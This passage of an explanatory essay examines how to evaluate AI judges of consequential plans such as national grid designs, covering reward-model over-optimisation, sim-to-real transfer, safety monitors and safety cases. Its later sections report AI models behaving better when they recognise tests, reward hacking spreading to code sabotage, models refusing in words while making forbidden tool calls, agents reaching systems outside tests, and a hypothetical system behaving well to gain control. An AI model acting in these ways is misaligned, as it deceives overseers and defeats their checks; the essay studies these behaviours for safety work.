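An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores. In the first example, with bell-curve errors, averaging three reward models with independent errors would raise the true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans from 2.3 to about 2.8. Taking the lowest of the three scores would also help against heavy tails if the models made their large errors on different plans. Neither method requires an expert to look at the new plans. But reward models trained on the same comparisons will share the reviewers' mistakes, and no way of combining their scores will reveal a drawback that is missing from all three. Ye and Benton averaged three versions of their weak judge, each with a different marking guide, and still saw over-optimisation.

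A developer with no expert able to judge the latest plans can also search less. In the heavy-tailed example, choosing from ten plans kept most of the benefit of choosing from 100 and avoided nearly all the damage of choosing from 1,000. Searching less produces a policy that improves only modestly on its starting point. That may be enough to find a somewhat better grid plan, but a pivotal act would need a plan far beyond anything the untrained policy was likely to write.

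## Whether results from safe tests hold in the real world

Even if a reward model ranks grid plans well, someone still has to test how the trained system behaves when it carries one out. An artificial setting is the safest place to do this, but the results often don't hold elsewhere. Robotics engineers know this problem well because they often train robots in simulation.

### Robots trained in simulation

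A robot that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and some could damage the robot or hurt people nearby. A simulated robot can fail safely, and a computer can run thousands of copies at once. But no simulator is exact. A real battery loses voltage under load, so a real arm may push with less force than its simulated copy. Commands arrive late, friction varies from place to place, and cameras pick up glare that the simulator left out. The resulting loss of performance or safety is called the sim-to-real gap.

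Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can also do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, much as it can exploit a reward model's. Engineers can reduce those errors by measuring the real robot's friction, weight and delays and adjusting the simulator to match, which is called calibration. They can also train a second model to correct the remaining errors. Christiano worked on a method of this kind in 2016, which adjusted each command so that a real arm would move as the simulated one had.

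Engineers can instead make the policy less sensitive to the simulator's mistakes. In domain randomisation, they randomly vary the simulator's settings during training, so the policy has to learn behaviour that works under all of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) suggested that with enough variety the real world might look like "just another variation". They trained a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

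Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tried the method on a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 settings, including the puck's friction, the weight of each part of the arm and the delay between commands. Some policies also had a memory of recent movements that could be used to estimate how the puck was sliding.

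| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, trained with randomisation | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memory, trained with randomisation | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The policy with memory still worked when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. Its success on the real arm depended on what they had varied in training. Success fell to 29% when they kept the delay between commands fixed during training, and to 48% when they kept the puck's friction fixed. These figures are rough because they come from only 17 and 27 trials, but the drops are large.

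Engineers using domain randomisation therefore don't need to know the exact friction or delay, but they do need to realise that both matter. They often combine the two remedies. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* describes the usual procedure in 2021, in which engineers first calibrate the simulator so that its random versions are likely to include one close to the real robot.

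The designers of a simulated power grid could similarly vary demand, gas prices and the weather. They might not think to vary how a neighbouring country responds to a new undersea cable, and they would have little data to calibrate that response. Aljalbout and colleagues note that even robot simulators usually represent people as simple agents that move in fixed patterns, and that a policy may learn to exploit this.

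### How errors grow with the length of a plan

Each attempt to push the puck with the real arm lasted about eight seconds. A simulator's errors have much longer to build up over a ten-year plan. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first proved in 2002, gives an upper bound on how far a simulator's estimate of a policy's value can be from the policy's true value.

At each step, a simulator gives probabilities for what will happen next. Let ε be the largest share of that probability that it ever puts in the wrong place. If ε is 0.001, the simulator and the real world agree on at least 99.9% of the probability at every step. For a plan of H steps whose whole value arrives at the end, a simple version of the bound is

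|V_real − V_sim| / V_max ≤ Hε

V_real is the plan's average value in the real world, V_sim is the simulator's estimate, and V_max is the most the plan could be worth. With ε = 0.001, the estimate for a ten-step plan can be wrong by at most 1% of V_max. For a 1,000-step plan, the limit is 100%. The bound is then uninformative, because a plan that looks perfect in simulation could still be worthless in reality.

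This version overstates the danger for long plans because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the simulator and the real world still agree. At least 1 − ε of the agreement survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^H remains after all H steps, and the error is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. They also derive a bound for plans that earn some of their value at every step.

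| Steps | Simple bound, all value at the end | Tighter bound, all value at the end | Tighter bound, value spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% (empty) | 63% | 37% |

All of these limits grow with the length of the plan. When value is spread over the steps, a longer plan also has more total value to misjudge, so in the original lemma the possible error in total value grows with the square of the plan's length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time.

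These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr use an example with permanent mistakes to show that their bound can't be improved. One state gives a reward at every step, and the other gives none and can't be left. The simulator leaves out a small chance of falling from the first state into the second. If people could instead repair each slip by the next step, losing one step's value, the average loss would stay at about 0.1% however long the plan was. A long grid plan that engineers can correct as they go may therefore be much safer than a shorter one that involves demolishing the old power stations.

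The lemma also implies that if a planner picks the policy that looks best in simulation, that policy's real value can fall short of the best available by up to twice the bound. ε has to cover every situation, including unusual ones that training leads the policy to seek out. A simulator that is accurate in ordinary conditions could be badly wrong about the conditions a clever plan relies on. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that better mathematics will not remove the dependence on plan length, so improvements have to come from how engineers train the simulator.

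### What differs when an AI system is the one being tested

Developers also test AI systems in artificial settings. They may give a system an invented employer, a mailbox of made-up messages and tools that return false data, then watch what it does. As with robots, they hope the results will hold in ordinary use.

Peng and colleagues could repeat the push on the real arm, see that a policy failed and change its training. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a general procedure that ends with testing in the real environment, then adjusting the simulator and training further. But a country can't build its grid repeatedly to test a plan, and if a pivotal act failed badly enough, nobody could try it again.

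Unlike a robot arm, an AI system might behave differently because it has recognised a simulation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the model more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests.

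Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

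Recognising a test can change what a model does, but doesn't always. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

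A hypothetical example shows why an evaluator might decline. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, the misbehaviour rate in tests is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

The measured rate is less than a quarter of the real rate. If a newer version recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%, although the system is no safer. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

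Li and colleagues point out that a test can also exaggerate the danger of ordinary use, since a system may behave badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The test could itself be dangerous if the system were wrong about being in a simulation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents under test had reached real systems outside the test. These cases show that the boundary around a test can fail, so developers can't assume that every failure in testing will be harmless. They are not evidence of how the agents would behave in ordinary use.

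### From chat to action

A system can behave well when it only has to write a reply and badly when it can act, even if it never suspects a test. The most relevant experiment for comparison training is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

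The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which required it to take actions with tools. Feedback on short conversations therefore improved the model's behaviour in similar conversations but left much of its other behaviour unchanged. The researchers had deliberately created conditions in which the model would learn to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. More varied safety training reduced the problem.

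Other studies have found a similar difference without first teaching a model to cheat. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then asked them to do things the rules forbade. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but also called the tools that retrieve and export the protected data. Even when the instructions stressed safety, the researchers found 219 cases across the six models in which a model refused in writing but made the forbidden tool calls anyway. Someone who compared only the written replies would have approved of these refusals, just as the evaluators approved of the robot hand.

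Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made the same kinds of harmful requests to five older open-weight models (which anyone can download), with and without giving them tools. When a model had refused a request in chat, it took a forbidden action on the matching request with tools between 10% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Adding safety reminders to the instructions lowered every model's rate, but the worst model's rate was still 39%.

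*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared how six newer models behaved in chat and when controlling a simulated robot arm. The instructions were harmless, but the scene contained a hazard. In one task, a person asked the robot to put everything that needed to stay cold in the fridge. One item was a *Salmonella* culture, and the fridge was only for laboratory chemicals. The model had the information it needed to notice the hazard in every version of the task. If the model declined, the person insisted up to three times.

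| Model | Dangerous action in chat | Dangerous action with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models together | 14% | 47% |

The three models in the table are open-weight. The other three, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Good behaviour in chat can therefore carry over to action, but Alt's results don't explain why it did so only for these three. The OpenAI and Anthropic models may have had more safety training on tasks with tools.

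The models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe cases across all six versions of the tasks. A judge that scored only their descriptions of the scene would have rated many of these models highly.

In early versions of Alt's study, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so he put one or two ordinary jobs before each dangerous one. The arm was simulated, so the study measures how behaviour changes between talking and acting in a simulator, not what would happen in a real laboratory.

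### One large shift or many small ones

Yudkowsky expects good behaviour learned in safe conditions to fail when a system becomes powerful enough that failure is fatal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that no training method in prospect involves such a drastic change. He expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase. If a system becomes ten times as capable by some measure, growing by the same percentage in each of ten rounds, each increase is only about 26%. People can give it new feedback after every round, so its good behaviour only has to carry over one small increase at a time.

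Christiano also expects warning signs. Developers constantly reward systems for impressive work, so training should select against a system that hides its abilities. Before anyone has an AI that can design nanotechnology, there should be other AIs that can do something slightly less impressive. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those qualities across the present range of human behaviour, though he accepts that the breeding might stop working far beyond that range.

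Like Shah, he accepts that developers have to get the first critical try right but rejects the idea that they can learn almost nothing beforehand. But he does not assume they will learn what they need to. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it.

If Yudkowsky is right, a system's skills should carry over to new conditions better than its good behaviour does, and fixes made under safe conditions should fail when conditions change enough. If Christiano is right, problems should appear early in milder forms, and further training should fix many of them before the stakes become extreme.

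The experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Anthropic's model could still program after chat-based safety training, but its improved behaviour didn't extend to programming tasks. The models in Alt's study could often recognise a hazard when controlling the arm but still went ahead. Both results resemble the split between skill and good behaviour that Yudkowsky predicts, and they appeared after a much smaller change than he has in mind. But researchers found these problems in experiments where the problems did little harm, and Anthropic's researchers reduced theirs with more varied training. The three closed models in Alt's study showed no measurable increase in dangerous actions between chat and the arm, although one still took them in 11% to 31% of cases, depending on the version of the task. These results are closer to what Christiano predicts.

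His reply also depends on systems being able to combine skills learned on short tasks into large projects. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks. They report that models able to solve hard problems in one step still forget earlier decisions, declare half-finished work complete or drift from their goal when a task takes hours. The survey suggests that skill at short tasks does not automatically make a model reliable on large projects. These failures may become less common, however, because the length of task that models can complete has been growing roughly exponentially.

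The survey also found that a single verdict at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task gets longer. Researchers have responded by giving feedback on individual steps in both training and testing. This fits Christiano's picture of learning from shorter tasks. It also creates a risk that training and testing will use the same mistaken measure of progress, so that the tests would not reveal the mistake.

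None of these studies tests the change that matters most to Yudkowsky, a sudden change in what a system has the opportunity to do. This can happen even when continuous training makes each increase in ability small. On the day a government gives an AI control of the national grid, the AI may be no more capable than it was the day before, yet it can do far more damage. The government could first hand over one town's network and watch what happened. That would be a real test with limited losses, but a system that behaved well in order to gain control of the whole grid would also pass it.

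Continuous feedback can only correct behaviour that people see. Christiano thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous, and some have started. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model. If nobody had seen how a system behaved outside tests, it would be harder to tell whether the technique had worked on it.

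## What an evaluation of consequential plans would need

Suppose a government wants a learned judge to help it choose between national grid plans. Officials would first want to know how often the judge prefers the worse plan, how often it approves a disastrous one, and whether those rates would hold for the plans in front of them. To find out, they would need five things:

1. Past plans with results that the testers know and the judge does not.
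2. A ladder of plans that become harder, slower and more dangerous, with training on the low rungs and testing on the higher ones.
3. Trials in which non-experts judge plans with AI help and experts grade their verdicts.
4. Plans that someone has built to look good and fail.
5. Staged execution, with forecasts written down in advance and points at which to stop.

Researchers have built some version of most of these, usually for small tasks in software or AI research.

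### Results the judge has not seen

Testers could show the judge two old grid plans, ask which was better, and compare its answer with what happened. But the language model inside the judge may have been trained on reports of the results, such as news of a blackout, and its recall would look like foresight. Coding tests already have this problem. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, came from weak tests or leaked training data.

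Removing names and dates would not help much if the length of a cable still identified the plan. Testers could limit the evaluation to plans whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, but the results of a ten-year plan come out gradually. By the time the final figures appear, the training data may include nine years of news about delays and rising costs. Private records from power companies would be safer, if testers could get enough of them.

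Luck also limits what past results can show. Suppose that, because of chance, the better of two plans turns out better only 80% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 80%, and testers would need many pairs to tell it from a mediocre one. If a judge is right on 75 pairs out of 100, its true accuracy could be from about 65% to 83%.

Questions about the future avoid the memory problem. An AI forecaster gives a probability that a new line will be working by December, and testers wait to see. They often use the Brier score:

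(p − o)²

p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the line is ready and 0.64 if it isn't. A forecaster that believes the chance is 80% expects the best average score from reporting 80%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

A forecaster can have a good average score and still miss the failures that matter most. If one plan in 100 ends in disaster, a forecaster that always gives a 1% chance of disaster has an average Brier score of about 0.01. That is close to the perfect score of 0, but the forecaster never identifies which plans are dangerous. Testers would have to separately report its forecasts for the plans that ended in disaster.

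Wen, Si and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 system to compare AI research methods, and researchers have scored its forecasts against real outcomes. The results concern fairly small experiments. They do not show whether the system could predict a blackout, or how accurate it would be if planners wrote proposals to score well with it.

If officials carried out only the plans the judge approved, they would never learn how many good plans it had rejected. On small projects, where mistakes do little harm, they could occasionally carry out a rejected plan chosen at random.

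### A ladder of difficulty, delay and stakes

A judge could do well on past plans and still fail on larger ones. Testers could look for this by arranging plans in order, for example:

| Plan | Time until the results are clear | Damage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resurfacing a street | Months | A bad road |
| Rebuilding a town's network | Two years | Local power cuts |
| Rebuilding a region's network | Five years | Long power cuts for several cities |
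| Rebuilding a national grid | Ten years | National blackouts |

The developer would train the judge on street repairs and test it on towns and regions, writing down the expected accuracy before each test. If the judge scores 90% on streets and 84% on towns, the developer might predict 78% for regions. A series of correct predictions would give some reason to trust the next one. But training on easy cases can stop helping as cases get harder, as it did for Burns and colleagues' chess models on the hardest puzzles.

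If difficulty, delay and stakes increase together, testers can't tell which one caused a fall in accuracy. They would therefore also need plans that are easy to judge but slow to produce results, and plans that are hard to judge but produce results quickly. The easy-to-hard experiments varied only difficulty.

Stakes are the hardest to vary, because nobody can cause national blackouts to test a judge. Testers could use small plans where the better choice depends on what can be undone. For example, one plan for replacing an office's computer system might delete the old records on the first day, while another keeps them for a year. If the new system fails, the first plan is much worse, but the office loses only some records. A judge that ignored irreversibility here would probably also ignore it in a national plan. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the judge would weigh irreversibility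 properly at that scale.

The length of the tasks also matters. In a 2026 post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a new model after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match the mix and length of those in real use.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, the design that Bowman and colleagues later used with their unreliable chatbot. A sandwiching study of grid plans would compare verdicts from four sources: non-experts alone, the AI alone, non-experts with AI help, and engineers with plenty of time.

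Suppose non-experts pick the better town plan 60% of the time, engineers 90%, and non-experts with AI help 81%. The help has closed 70% of the gap between non-experts and engineers. But if the AI alone scores 85%, involving people made the verdicts less accurate. A government might still want people involved in case the AI is hostile, but it would have to show separately that they can notice hostility.

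Sandwiching also depends on the experts being right. In the forecasting experiments, experts often could not tell which research ideas would work, which suggests that testers should also check experts against outcomes. Experts can also be inconsistent. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, the expert model's repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If two plans differ by 5 points and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the expert ranks them correctly only about 76% of the time. Averaging four scores for each plan raises this to about 92%, but does not correct errors that the expert repeats.

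Sandwiching can show that a method works on plans that experts can grade. Testers would have to extrapolate from those results to judge whether it works on plans that no expert can grade.

### Plans built to look good and fail

If one plan in 100 is disastrous, a set of 300 ordinary plans contains about three disastrous ones, too few to show how often a judge misses them. Testers can create more by planting flaws in good plans. For example, they could move a backup line into the same valley as the main line. Each line would still pass its own checks, but one landslide would cut both.

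The closest existing test is AgentMonBench, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* It tests monitors, AI models that review another system's work and pick out decisions a person should check. The benchmark has three parts with 100 cases each, all from software engineering.

In the part named SilentSwap, an AI system planted five small flaws in each software project so that it no longer did what its documentation described. One change accepted similar answers where the project had required exact ones, which altered the meaning of a test score. The project's existing tests had to pass both before and after each change, while a new test written for that change had to pass before it and fail after it. The researchers also ran each new test with only its own change present, with only the other four, and with all five, to check that the right change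 caused the failure. People then reviewed the written explanations of the changes.

Grid testers could copy much of this procedure. They would have to show in a simulator that the original plan survives a landslide and the altered one doesn't, while both pass the usual checks.

Another part, SpecGAP, removes requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor must find choices in the code that the instructions no longer determine. The third, FeedbackTrace, uses real conversations in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and must find the decision that caused it.

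Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first on the original material and then on a version that a program had organised by what the code or the agent did. These are the best scores any model achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding choices that the instructions leave open (SpecGAP) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Explaining how planted changes alter the software (SilentSwap) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
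| Finding the decision a user later objected to (FeedbackTrace) | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The monitors also did worse with longer records. In the shortest third of the conversations, three of the models cited at least one key piece of evidence 67% of the time on average, compared with 42% in the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the 42% figure by about 11 points. All eight models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more of it. Two other AI models did the grading for the scores in the table.

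AgentMonBench measures whether a monitor can direct a person's attention to the right decision, but not whether the person then makes the right choice. FeedbackTrace covers only decisions that users noticed and objected to, but the worst flaw in a grid plan might go unnoticed for years. The AI system that planted the SilentSwap flaws designed them to get past existing tests, not past a monitor looking for them.

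A tougher test would have one team, or an AI, write flawed plans designed to win the judge's approval. The testers would need new flaws for every round, because a judge trained on the old ones might learn only to recognise those.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose people carry out n approved plans and none fails. If each plan has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

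(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. With only about 200 countries, 300 trials of ten-year national grid plans would take more than a decade even if every country took part. A pivotal act can't be tried before it is carried out for real. Even if it succeeded, the upper limit would still be 95%, and the result would come after the decision had been made.

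The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of 30 plans, and the judge gives every version of a plan the same verdict, testers have effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

Trials from another setting count only if the settings are alike in whatever affects failure. Suppose 300 clean trials support a limit of 1%, but 5% of real cases involve conditions that never appeared in the trials. In the worst case, the system fails in all of those, and the limit becomes

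0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

More trials of the old kind could never bring it below 5%. Changing the system can cause the same problem. If a developer retrains the model or changes its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it step by step, the old trials may no longer describe the system in use. Chen and colleagues point out that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks with a better harness.

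### What an approval is worth

Even an accurate judge's approval means little without knowing how common bad plans are. Suppose one plan in 100 is bad, and the judge catches 95% of the bad plans but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 plans, the results are:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good plans | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All plans | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

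Only 16% of the rejected plans are bad. Reviewers who check every rejection will find about five good plans for each bad one, and may start to assume that the judge is wrong. Approval is much more informative, because it lowers the chance that a plan is bad from one in 100 to about one in 1,900.

That is very good screening for street repairs. But if officials approve 1,000 plans that could each ruin the country, there is still about a 41% chance that at least one is bad.

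The result also depends on who writes the plans. If half of the plans are bad, the same judge approves 250 bad plans for every 4,750 good ones, so 5% of its approvals are mistakes. If the planner has also learned to hide flaws and the judge catches only half of the bad plans, about a third of its approvals are mistakes. Testing the judge on honest plans would not reveal either change.

Testers would also have to allow for uncertainty in the 95% figure. If a judge catches 95 of 100 planted flaws, its true catch rate for flaws of that kind could be from about 89% to 98%. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 0.1%, the judge would have to catch about 3,000 planted flaws in a row.

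### Carrying out a plan in stages

The tests described so far take place before anyone approves a real plan. Once officials approve one, they can begin with a part whose failure they could recover from. Before an AI takes over one town's power network, for example, they might record an estimated 3% chance that the average household will lose power for more than five hours in the first winter, and agree to return control to human operators if that happens or if the AI takes any action outside its authority. Writing the limit down in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that a bad winter was acceptable.

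Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity after an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Any false alarm that staff can't rule out in that time therefore stops legitimate work.

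OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach the public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

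OpenAI also used the failures of its long-running model to write new evaluations, and found that improving the model on them made it behave more safely in real use. To test its new monitoring, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A replay tests whether safeguards would catch known kinds of failure, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds.

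These stages test how an AI system behaves, not whether its plan for a country is wise. Evaluating a plan for a power grid would also require scoring forecasts about prices, construction and power cuts. Staging also can't test the final, irreversible step of a plan.

### Safety cases

Companies in some dangerous industries bring their evidence together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a judge of grid plans might include a claim that the judge rarely approves a disastrous plan, results from tests with planted flaws to support that claim, and an explanation of why those flaws resemble real ones. A critic could then challenge any of these.

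OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

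The guidelines cover checking training data, isolating the model, live monitoring and investigating incidents. They also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits that block further progress. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. A safety case that met them would argue that a training run was unlikely to cause harm, but it would not show that the finished model could judge a grid plan.

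Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement on current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give testers more to learn from. If 300 runs caused no harm but safeguards stopped 20 attempts, the model's own behaviour is much less reassuring than the lack of harm suggests.

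*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of safety argument, one of which is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Developers could not use that argument for an AI strong enough to perform a pivotal act. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that its setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim could hold for an AI that reviews thousands of small repairs, but not for one that approves a single irreversible plan, even if the other three claims were true.

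### Approving the first bridge of its kind

Yudkowsky would object that no evaluation of this sort can cover a first critical try, because all of its evidence comes from conditions where failure is survivable. One reply is that engineers regularly approve structures without precedent. They can approve a record-breaking bridge without testing full-size copies by loading steel samples to the breaking point, testing a scale model in a wind tunnel, and calculating how the whole bridge will behave.

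The engineers' inference is sound mainly because they know which physical laws connect the tests to the bridge. If they double every dimension of a design, its weight increases eightfold, but the cross-sectional area of its supports increases only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. An engineer who knows this can use a small model to predict how a large structure will behave, even though the two behave differently.

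Engineers also know a good deal about how the parts affect one another and what conditions the bridge will meet. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary between a system and its surroundings, then argue that the system is safe within a stated range of conditions, such as a maximum load and wind speed. They usually consider intended use, not sabotage. They can also add a margin by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require, and the steel behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

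Even so, the method can fail. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 64 kilometres an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for how wind could make such a slender deck twist. This effect had mattered little in stiffer bridges, so their good record gave false reassurance. After studying the collapse, engineers made wind-tunnel tests a normal part of designing long bridges.

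Engineers know how a small bridge's behavior relates to a large one's, but no known law relates a learned judge's accuracy on small plans to its accuracy on large ones. An accuracy of 90% on town networks does not imply any particular accuracy on national grids. There is also no obvious way to add a safety margin, because a reward model's scores have no fixed unit in which to measure one. Long argues that applying safety engineering to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. Safety engineering also usually focuses on intended use, which is a poor fit for a planner that might be looking for a flaw its reviewers will miss.

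The engineering reply is still fairly strong for much of a national grid plan. The same physical laws govern a test cable and the one under the sea, engineers can add spare capacity, and the country can build one line at a time. The reply is weaker for gas prices and neighbouring countries' responses, where no comparable law connects the tests to the outcome.

The most important uncertainties about a pivotal act are of the second kind. Developers could test whether a machine can disable a chip, or whether an AI stops when its operators ask. But to predict from those tests what the AI would do once nobody could stop it, they would also need to know what its behaviour depends on and how that changes as it becomes more powerful. Without that knowledge, even 3,000 successful tests on an AI that people can stop would not justify predicting a failure rate of 0.1% for one they can't stop.
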